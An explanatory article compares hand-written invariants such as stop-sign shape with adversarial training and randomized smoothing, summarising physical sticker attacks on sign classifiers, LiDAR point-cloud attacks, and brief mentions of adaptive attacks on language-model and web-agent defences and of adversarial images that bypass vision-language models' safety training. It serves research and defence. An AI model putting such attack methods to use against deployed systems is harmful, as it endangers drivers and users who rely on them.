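# Hand-written invariants versus learned robustness: when domain knowledge can be trusted to protect a machine-learning system

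## Invariants, adversarial inputs and what it takes to trust a rule

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a computer file, to one answer on a fixed list. Most modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on inputs that resemble those examples, but an attacker can often construct an input that they get wrong. Engineers have two broad ways to make this harder. They can train the model on attacked or noisy inputs until it resists them, which produces learned robustness. Or they can write something people already know about the task into the system, as a rule, a constraint, a symmetry or a fixed order of decisions. Such hand-specified structure usually rests on an invariant, which is a property that stays the same as long as the correct answer does. For example, stop signs in the United States are octagons, so an object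 of any other shape is not a stop sign, whatever its colours.

The stop sign is also a common target. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built a neural network that told 17 common American signs apart with 91% accuracy on ordinary test images, then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. With the stickers on, the network labelled the sign Speed Limit 45 from all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary tests, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from a moving car. Without the stickers, it labelled every frame correctly. A passer-by would probably take the stickers for graffiti, as the researchers intended, and still see a stop sign.

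The pattern on the stickers came out of an optimisation. The researchers looked for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

M is a mask that confines the change to sticker-shaped patches. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term averages over many photographs xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ fits the stickers to the angle and distance of each photograph, and J is small when the classifier f outputs y*, the answer the attacker wants. The averaging makes one set of stickers work from many viewpoints.

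Such stickers do not fool every car on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced this attack and two later ones, and tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. Of the 30 combinations they tested, 28 never worked. The other two hid the stop sign from one car model every time, but in only three runs.

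### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model gives a wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a model f, an input x with true label y, a distance measure D and a small number ε, x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. For images, D is often the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Other choices are the ℓ₂ norm, which is straight-line distance, and ℓ₀, which counts how many pixels changed. The definition assumes, as the paper states, that changes this small don't alter the true label.

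A defence can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any error at all or a particular one, such as Speed Limit 45. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Eykholt and colleagues used a white-box attack. Wang and colleagues worked black-box, computing their stickers on public models and hoping that the effect would carry over to the cars. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. This assumption is easy to accept for invariants, since the shape of a stop sign, for example, is public knowledge.

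It is harder to define what the attacker may change. Most research uses norm-bounded attacks, where x′ must lie within ε of x. Stickers break that rule because they change a few patches of the image a great deal. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel usually breaks it too, although hardly anyone would notice the shift. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attacker would have to keep the change invisible, but found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Carlini and colleagues grant that the norm-bounded setting is narrow, but defend it as a minimum standard because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Success in one setting does not carry over to the other, and *Physical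 AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and vehicles, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

Defences also tend to pass the tests that their inventors choose, so they need to be tested with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nearly all had already passed adaptive tests by their own inventors, yet all thirteen were much weaker than reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports two defences for language models that let through about 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. An adaptive attacker does not need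 access to the model's internals. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker gets only ten rounds of queries to the defended system. If a defence checks an invariant, an adaptive attacker knows which property it checks and will either leave that property unchanged or try to forge it.

A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it answers correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs it answers correctly. The two can differ widely, even in a network trained to resist attacks. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained such a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object, and it got 83.68% of clean images right and 38.77% of attacked ones. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the trade-off between robustness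 and accuracy as inherent. Robust accuracy is also harder to measure. Tests on random inputs are a poor measure of it because they can easily miss a rare failure that an attacker would search for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion trials has just under a 0.1% chance of failing during a million of them. A weak attack also misses failures that a better one would find, so a measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit.

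### An invariant as a relation between inputs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also supply a definition of invariant that is general enough to cover both ways of defending a model. Let X be the set of all possible inputs. An invariant I is a relation on X, meaning a set of pairs of inputs, I ⊆ X × X. For shape, let S be a function that returns the shape of the object in an input. Then

(x, x′) ∈ I if and only if S(x) = S(x′).

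A clean stop sign and the same sign with stickers form such a pair, but a stop sign and a round speed-limit sign do not. The system enforces the invariant by rejecting any label that the sign's shape rules out. As long as it identifies the octagon correctly, no arrangement of stickers can make it label a stop sign as a round or rectangular sign.

The norm-bounded setting has the same form. There the relation is

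I_ε = {(x, x′) : ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε},

and the defender wants f(x) = f(x′) for its pairs. Learned robustness therefore has an invariant behind it as well. The differences lie in who chooses the relation and how the system enforces it. In adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) or randomized smoothing (taking the commonest answer over many noisy copies of an input), a researcher picks a general-purpose distance that would serve equally for road signs or cats, and the network learns, more or less well, to keep its answer steady within it. With the octagon, someone who knows about road signs picks the relation, and a separate step in the program can enforce it.

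Some cases fall in between. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines a classifier as G-invariant if f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every input x and every environment e, where G is a model of how inputs change between environments, such as from day to night. Whoever builds G chooses how the original and changed inputs are related, and this relation can be much richer than a distance.

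The shape and distance relations can be written in the same notation, but they support different inferences. The distance rule says that two inputs that are close together should get the same label. The shape rule says that two inputs with the same label must have the same shape, as two stop signs do. Inputs with the same shape may still have different labels, as round signs often do, so the shape rule can only exclude labels. The distance rule can determine the label, but only within a small neighbourhood. Putting stickers on a sign moves its image far outside that neighbourhood without changing the sign's shape.

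Sameness of shape also differs from closeness in that it sorts all inputs into separate groups, because two inputs with the same shape as a third have the same shape as each other. A long enough chain of small steps can lead from any photograph to any other, so a classifier that gave the same answer to every close pair would have to give the same answer to every photograph. In practice, researchers require the answer to stay the same only around inputs drawn from real data.

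### Conventions, physical laws and functional necessities

Invariants come from different places, and the origin of an invariant has a lot to do with how it can fail.

Some invariants are conventions. Stop signs are octagons because authorities chose that shape and keep using it. A convention can be very reliable, but it can differ between countries and change over time. Also, no physical law prevents an attacker from printing an octagonal poster.

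Other invariants are physical laws. The total electric current flowing into a junction of wires equals the total flowing out. No attacker can alter that, but a monitoring system relies on meter readings, which an attacker may be able to falsify. The law still makes the attack harder. If 5 amperes and 3 amperes flow in and 8 flow out, an attacker who changes the 8 to a 6 leaves 2 amperes unaccounted for and has to tamper with a second meter to hide the gap.

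The remaining kind is the functional necessity, a property the attacker keeps fixed because the attack needs it. For example, a malicious file has to contain something that does the harm. Carlini and colleagues use malware as an example of a setting where the size of the change may not matter, since an attacker can rewrite a malicious program freely as long as it still works and escapes detection. It is hard to say exactly what the attack needs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that malware writers already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the decryption routine, so a rule about particular bytes can fail while the harmful behaviour stays the same. Research on conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the attack, looks for rules that still work after such changes.

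In their survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) list equations, symbolic logic, knowledge graphs (networks of facts about how things relate) and probabilities among the common ways to write domain knowledge down. They argue that purely data-driven defences lack the reasoning needed to catch illogical answers, which fits the stop sign failure. That is a reason to try rules, but it gives little evidence about whether the rules hold up under attack.

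### Four questions to ask of a rule

A hand-written rule can still be attacked. Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarial inputs can also fool hand-crafted classifiers and people.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four commercial car models they tested remember a detected sign until the car has passed the spot, even if the sign has been out of sight for a minute. This looks like a hand-written invariant that signs do not vanish. Suppose a car gets ten chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.5, independently. To hide a real sign from a car with this memory, the attacker must succeed all ten times, which has a probability of about 0.001. To make the car register a fake sign, the attacker needs only one success, which has a probability of about 0.999. The rule therefore protects well against hidden signs but makes fake ones easier to introduce.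 Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise the same worry more generally, that enforcing an invariant could create new weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory is one reason why so many of their attacks failed, but it cannot be the only one, since the car they did fool has the memory and the one without it resisted every attack.

Whether to trust a particular rule seems to come down to four questions.

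1. Is the rule true where the system operates? Japan's stop sign is a downward-pointing triangle, so an octagon rule from American roads would reject every genuine one.
2. Can the attacker change the property cheaply? Stickers leave the octagon intact, but a bag hides it for the price of a bag.
3. Does the system read the property correctly? Chandrasekaran and colleagues' classifier, which sorts signs by shape first, uses a laser scanner as its auxiliary detector (the separate component that reads the property), and that detector was right on 98.01% of test signs, so about two in a hundred went wrong before anyone attacked.
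4. Does the rule settle enough of the answer to matter? A limit of 30 and a limit of 80 are both round signs in Germany, and shape cannot tell them apart.

Even the first question takes more care than it seems to. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the American stop sign as an octagon, but write that in Germany "hexagonal road signs can only be Stop signs". The German stop sign also has eight sides. This mistake is harmless in an article, but a program would enforce it as a rule.

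The answers also depend on the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a faulty malware classifier may still be worth having if it relies on features that are hard to alter, and what counts as hard depends on who is attacking and what they stand to gain.

Making a rule more specific can make it less reliable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest adding location to shape, on the grounds that a highway cannot have stop signs. The combined rule narrows down the answer more than shape alone does, but it is false when a road crew puts up a temporary stop sign on a highway.

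## Robustness learned from data

Learned robustness doesn't require anyone to find or maintain a rule, because training determines which properties of the input the model relies on. The two main methods are adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over a trained network's predictions on noisy copies of an input and provides a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

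### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct answer y a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each input:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

E is the average over training examples (x, y), and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. In the most common benchmark, S contains every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

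Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. Training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

δ ← proj_S( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L) )

The gradient ∇_δ L gives the direction that raises the loss for each colour value. Each step moves the value by α in that direction, and proj_S then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps with α = 2/255. If the random starting change to a colour value is +3/255 and its gradient stays positive, the change grows to 5/255, then 7/255, then 9/255, which the projection reduces to 8/255.

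The outer minimisation then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ, as ordinary training does with x. The search for δ starts again for the next batch of images, using the new weights, so the network always trains on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. Bartoldson and colleagues used a common variant called TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Weighting the penalty more heavily generally raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

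### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training comes without a guarantee, because a better search than PGD may find a harmful δ that PGD missed. Randomized smoothing provides one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To classify x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the underlying network on many such noisy copies, and returns the commonest answer. Suppose the network gives the leading class A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B. Then no change δ can alter the smoothed answer if its ℓ₂ length is below

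R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the distribution below it.

The formula follows from how much a shift in x can change the vote. When an attacker moves x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the original cloud. In the worst case, A's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) and B's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two are equal when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

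For example, if colour values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and this radius covers an attack that changes each of them by just under 3/255. It does not cover stickers, because a sticker that shifts one value in twenty by 0.5 has an ℓ₂ length of about 6.2, nearly ten times the radius.

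The program also has to estimate p_A from a finite number of votes. Even if the votes from 100,000 noisy copies are all for A, they show only that p_A is at least 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. That caps R at about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise raises the cap, but it also hides more of the picture, so the network makes more mistakes.

### Where the records stand

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the usual leaderboard for learned robustness. It ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and its maintainers invite anyone with a stronger adaptive attack to submit a lower figure. They accept only models that have usable gradients, behave deterministically and run no optimisation loop while classifying, since defences that break these conditions often make attacks harder to compute without making the model more robust. The conditions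 exclude randomized smoothing, although Croce and colleagues recognise that this concern does not apply to methods with proofs.

Its two most relevant test sets here are CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest entries in both tables date from 2024, and at least two groups have reported higher ImageNet scores elsewhere. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained on about a billion web images and beat the previous record by 11.4 points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 71.54%, slightly higher than theirs.

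| Test set and largest change per colour value | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench leader, MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

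*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the model MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, but RobustBench's own table ranks it second, with 73.10%. A stronger attack on MeanSparse could explain the difference.

Progress has been much faster on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The 2019 entry on ImageNet scores 29.22%, and the best result has since more than doubled. The best 2019 entry on CIFAR-10 scores 59.53%, and five years of work added about 14 points. The best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of the images under changes that people would mostly not notice.

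### What more compute can buy

To find out how far scale could take adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the results with curves of the form

L(N, D) = a/N^p + b/D^q + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and a, b, p and q are constants. E is the loss that would remain if both N and D were infinite. Their full version also lets b and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

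According to the fit, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same compute, beat it by about one point. The fit also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. The paper's own record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

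Much of the error that would remain at that ceiling seems to come from the test itself. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Their answers suggested that the labelled object was no longer recognisable in 727 of them. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three colleagues are a small panel, but it is encouraging that two such different methods agree. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, so most of its failures are still real.

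In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, nearly all without adversarial training. Their attacks covered photographs with coloured geometric masks, shifted their colours, or added fog and other disturbances, but never used a model's gradients. In their joint fit, ten times as many parameters cut the attack success rate by 12.5 percentage points, while ten times as much data cut it by only half a point. Careful selection of data seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million curated images and failed on 10.3% of attacks, slightly fewer than models that had seen about 155 times as many images. These results apply to attackers who use fairly little information about the model. Attacks that use gradients can reduce the accuracy of a network with ordinary training to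 zero, as the table above shows.

### Models that combine vision and language

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, inherit the problem from their image encoders. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA, a widely used open model. It answered an average of 54.6% of questions correctly across four test sets when the images were clean, but none correctly under the strongest attack, which limited changes to the image to 8/255.

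Adversarial training applied directly to this model lowered clean accuracy to 36.5% and left robust accuracy at zero. Training worked only after Malik and colleagues replaced the image encoder with one already adversarially trained on web images and their captions. That encoder belongs to the same family as the ImageNet model of Wang, Li and colleagues. The new encoder alone raised robust accuracy to 25.9%. Adversarial training of the language side then raised it to 30.2%, with clean accuracy at 49.4%.

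The type of training data also mattered in an experiment with CLIP, the usual encoder in such systems, which learned by matching web images to captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that adversarial training works better when it keeps this matching task than when it switches to a set of labelled classes, as is common. Its best version averaged 55.84% accuracy on clean images and 38.39% under attack, but the attacks could change each colour value by only 1/255.

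Vision-language models did much better in a study of driving. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, fine-tuned such models on driving tasks and tested them on German road signs with adversarial shadows across them. Without any adversarial training, one model kept about 98% accuracy and another about 83%, while two conventional networks fell to 56% and 23%. This does not contradict the collapse of LLaVA, because an attacker using a shadow has only a few choices of shape and position, whereas one making a white-box pixel attack can adjust every colour value using the model's own gradients. It would be risky to take the shadow result as evidence of general robustness.

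### The price in compute and clean accuracy

Adversarial training is slow because every update requires computing a new attack. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The most robust networks also tend to be larger and need far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting model used 500 million training images for a task with only ten classes.

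The loss of clean accuracy is larger than it appears on RobustBench, because the leading robust networks are much bigger than the ordinary ones listed beside them. On CIFAR-10 the leader is 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the same table, and on ImageNet the leader is ahead. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, where figures for one existed, and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, so the RobustBench leader makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on clean images.

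Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker has altered a share q of the inputs, and all mistakes are equally costly. The CIFAR-10 leader then beats the ordinary network in the RobustBench table if

0.9368(1 − q) + 0.7371q > 0.9478(1 − q),

which holds once q exceeds about 1.5%. Against the 99.5% model, if that model fails on every attacked image, the threshold is about 7%. An operator who expects fewer attacks than this would lose accuracy overall by choosing the robust network, although a single missed stop sign may matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

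### Attacks outside the training set

The min-max formula protects only against changes in S, though the benefit sometimes extends further. Malik and colleagues found that their robust models also produced much less toxic text when attackers used altered images to bypass the models' safety training, even though the models had not been trained on such attacks. Adversarial training also helps on average against common disturbances such as blur and noise.

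Despite the average, some losses are large. In one example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in heavy fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. A car that used one of these networks for protection against attackers would be worse at driving in fog.

Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on pictures partly covered by coloured geometric masks. Its new resistance carried over to masks with other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in unfamiliar colours. To a person, a mask's colour is obviously irrelevant to what lies behind it, but the training data did not include this variation in colour. A programmer could state invariance to mask colour in one line, provided that someone thought of it beforehand.

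In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' tests of road-sign networks, adversarial training raised the two conventional networks' accuracy under shadows to 69% and 60%, but lowered their accuracy on clean images from about 95% to 74% and 68%. Robust training can also make a network insensitive to changes that alter the correct answer.

### Why it remains the standard defence

Still, unlike most rival defences, adversarial training has largely kept working when researchers attacked it seriously. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely. Adversarial training with PGD was among the defences that held up.

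Later evaluations have often lowered its scores, but usually only modestly. For example, AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of one 2020 RobustBench entry from a reported 58% to 53.42%. Malik and colleagues tested a simpler defence that offers weaker assurance. Adding random noise to each picture before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA model restored much of the lost accuracy, even against an attacker who averaged over many noisy views, but they acknowledge that the defence fails against an adaptive attacker with full white-box access. Randomized smoothing also relies on noise, but its certificate holds against every attack inside the radius, including attacks not yet invented.

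The method is also general. Engineers need examples, labels and a way to generate attacks, and they can reuse most of the procedure across tasks. Even malware detectors can learn from attacked files. For a task such as telling cats from dogs, a hand-written rule is hard to imagine.

### Robust features and features with names

It is tempting to think that adversarial training makes a network discover the rules that a person would have written. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a more precise account of what it finds. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature be any function h that turns an input into a number. The feature is useful if

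E[ y · h(x) ] > 0,

meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if

E[ min_{δ ∈ S} y · h(x + δ) ] > 0,

so that the connection survives the attacker's best change.

Many useful features fail the second test. To show this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, almost all the labels looked wrong, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The slight alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes, in patterns that people do not notice.

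Adversarial training steers a network away from such patterns, but the remaining features need not have names. Suppose the middle of a picture has an average redness of 0.6 for stop signs and 0.3 for other signs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the dividing line is 0.45. An attacker limited to 8/255 can move this average by only 0.03, while a typical stop sign has a margin of 0.15. Redness is therefore a robust feature under this threat model, although a shadow or a red advertisement could defeat it. The attacker can also shift any other weighted sum of colour values by at most 8/255 if the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. Most such sums correspond to nothing that a person could describe. An octagon detector would instead have to respond to eight-sided outlines of any colour, anywhere in the picture.

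Robust features overlap somewhat with human perception. Most of Bartoldson and colleagues' human judges gave the same wrong answer as their best network on some of the attacked images, which suggests that the network was using cues that people use too. The overlap is far from complete, though. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes.

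The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The design forces an average of 50%, because exactly one network in each pair can match a given person's choice, so these figures show only that no network did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, allow a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that higher robust accuracy went with closer agreement with people.

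They point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images and leaves the boundaries between classes unconstrained elsewhere. The octagon rule applies just as well to a sign unlike any training photograph. The property it depends on is also explicit, so an engineer can ask whether that property holds in a new country or how easily an attacker could change it. If a network relies on an unnamed weighted sum of colour values, the engineer can do little except test the network again.

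## Classifying road signs by shape first

To use the octagon rule, a program has to measure a sign's shape and use it to narrow the possible answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues built a classifier that does this in two steps. A root classifier assigns the sign to one of five shapes: circle, triangle, inverted triangle, octagon or rectangle. A leaf classifier for that shape then chooses only among the signs that have it.

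The root uses data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to many points on a surface. These points give the outline of a sign but not the print on it, so the leaves use the camera image. The leaves classify with randomized smoothing, which gives each answer a certified radius.

The images came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains about 50,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes. The scans came from KITTI, a set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe, in which the researchers found 3,138 signs with matching LiDAR points. The root got the shape right for 98.01% of its test signs.

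Shape narrows the possible classes much more for some signs than for others. Of the 43 classes, 25 are round and 15 are upward-pointing triangles. The stop, give-way and priority-road signs each have a unique shape. Their leaves each have only one possible class, so once the root has found the right shape, no change to the camera image can alter the result.

### Why fewer labels widen the margin

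For the other 40 classes, an attacker can still aim for another sign of the same shape, but a shorter list of labels can make this harder. Let α_l be the share of the votes that go to label l, and let c be the leading label. Its margin over a set L of permitted labels is

H(L) = α_c − max { α_l : l in L, l ≠ c }.

Removing labels from L cannot raise the maximum, so the margin never shrinks. The certified radius depends on the same two shares and also never shrinks.

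Suppose σ is 0.5 and the image shows a round sign. The correct label gets 80% of the votes, a triangular sign gets 15%, another round sign gets 3%, and the last 2% go to other triangular signs. Without the shape rule, the runner-up is the triangular sign, and the radius is

R = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.15)) = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47.

If the root excludes triangles, the runner-up is the round sign with 3%:

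R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.88) = 0.68.

The gain comes entirely from the change of runner-up. If the sign with 15% had been round too, the rule would have added nothing.

The paper also rescales the shares. Its leaves take the outputs of one network trained on all 43 classes, drop the labels with the wrong shape, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. In the example, this would turn 0.80 and 0.03 into 0.96 and 0.04, and the formula would then give a radius of 0.90.

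The smoothing theorem does not cover that last step. The proof by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter compares the leading label with each rival separately, using the share of noisy copies that each one receives. The radius of 0.68 is therefore valid, but rescaling the totals afterwards does not change those shares and so does not justify a larger radius. Their paper also describes a worst-case network for which the 0.68 radius is exact. For that network, a change of length 0.70 cuts the correct label's share from 80% to 28.8% and raises the round rival's from 3% to 31.5%, so the answer changes well inside the supposed radius of 0.90.

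Dropping the labels before the vote would be valid, because each noisy copy would then vote for its most likely round sign and the theorem would apply to the new count. But the radius would depend on which labels receive the 17% of votes that had gone to triangles. It is 0.94 if they all go to the correct label and 0.42, less than without the rule, if they all go to the competing round label. The paper's description fits either procedure, so its claim that renormalising can only raise the certificate should be treated with some caution.

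The alternative is to train a new leaf for each shape. In tests on individual round signs, retraining raised some certificates about twentyfold but lowered many others. Renormalising raised some almost sevenfold, though most signs gained little. Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose to renormalise, partly because it requires training only one network.

### The weakest part sets the guarantee

An attacker can change the final answer by fooling either the root or the leaf. If r_root and r_leaf are the radii within which each keeps its answer, the guarantee for the whole classifier is

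R = min(r_root, r_leaf).

If the root in the example had a radius of 0.30, the whole classifier's radius would fall from 0.68 to 0.30, and the flat classifier, with a radius of 0.47, would be the better choice. Putting a hand-written rule on top of a network therefore helps only if the program can identify the property the rule depends on more robustly than it could identify the answer directly.

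LiDAR is attractive because an attacker who changes only the camera image cannot affect the root, so r_root is infinite and the whole classifier's radius equals the leaf's. If the attacker can also change the scan, the formula is harder to apply, because changes to the scan are measured in centimetres and changes to the image in colour values.

### What the rule added on road signs

To measure the benefit, the researchers tested each leaf on 3,000 images of signs of its shape and compared it with a smoothed network of the same kind that chose among all the labels. Certified accuracy here is the share of images that a classifier classifies correctly with a certificate.

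| Signs and noise level | Average radius, all labels | Average radius, shape first | Certified accuracy, all labels | Certified accuracy, shape first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, σ = 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 77.74% | 79.25% |
| Round, σ = 0.5 | 1.620 | 1.642 | 56.54% | 58.39% |
| Round, σ = 1 | 2.327 | 2.400 | 31.69% | 35.47% |
| Triangular, σ = 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 71.60% | 76.45% |
| Triangular, σ = 0.5 | 1.641 | 1.659 | 50.67% | 58.94% |
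| Triangular, σ = 1 | 2.223 | 2.233 | 20.41% | 32.78% |

The radius grew by only about 3% at most, and by 0.6% for round signs at the lowest noise level. According to the paper, the gains are small because the strongest competing class for a round sign is usually another round sign, which remains a candidate after the shape is identified.

Accuracy improved more, especially for triangular signs under heavy noise. The network seems to have often mistaken these triangles for signs of other shapes, and removing the labels for other shapes corrected some of these mistakes. But a footnote in the paper describes the overall certified accuracy of the two classifiers as comparable.

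The results in the table also appear to be calculated with the shape already known. The table covers 6,000 images, but only 3,138 signs had scans, so many of the images cannot have passed through the LiDAR root. If the root fails on 2% of signs regardless of how hard the image is, the 79.25% for round signs drops to 77.7%, which is no better than the classifier without the rule. The 32.78% for triangular signs drops to 32.1%, which is still a large improvement. An engineer deciding whether to add a shape reader would want to know which case is closer to road conditions.

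### Attacks on the laser scan

To check the claim that stickers cannot affect the root, the researchers scanned real signs made of different materials. Even large stickers left the point clouds unchanged, so the claim seems sound.

Attacks on the points themselves worked much better. The researchers trained another shape reader, PointNet, which was about 98% accurate on clean scans, and then searched for small shifts in the points that would make it output a chosen shape. This succeeded in 98% of attempts when the target was a triangle, 91% for a circle, 89% for an inverted triangle and 32% for a diamond. By the paper's rough upper estimate, the average shifts amounted to between one and three centimetres of depth.

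Chandrasekaran and colleagues set these attacks aside because their threat model covers only changes that people would miss, and people might notice these shifts. This reason is weak because few drivers would notice a centimetre of relief on a sign, and attackers seldom need to be invisible. A better reason is that the researchers shifted the points only in a data file. A real attacker would have to build a surface that produces the right points from a moving car, despite the scanner's limited resolution, which the researchers did not try. A different attack, which added points resembling a small ball fixed to the sign, failed for most target shapes. The threat model also excludes active attacks, which send false signals to the scanner.

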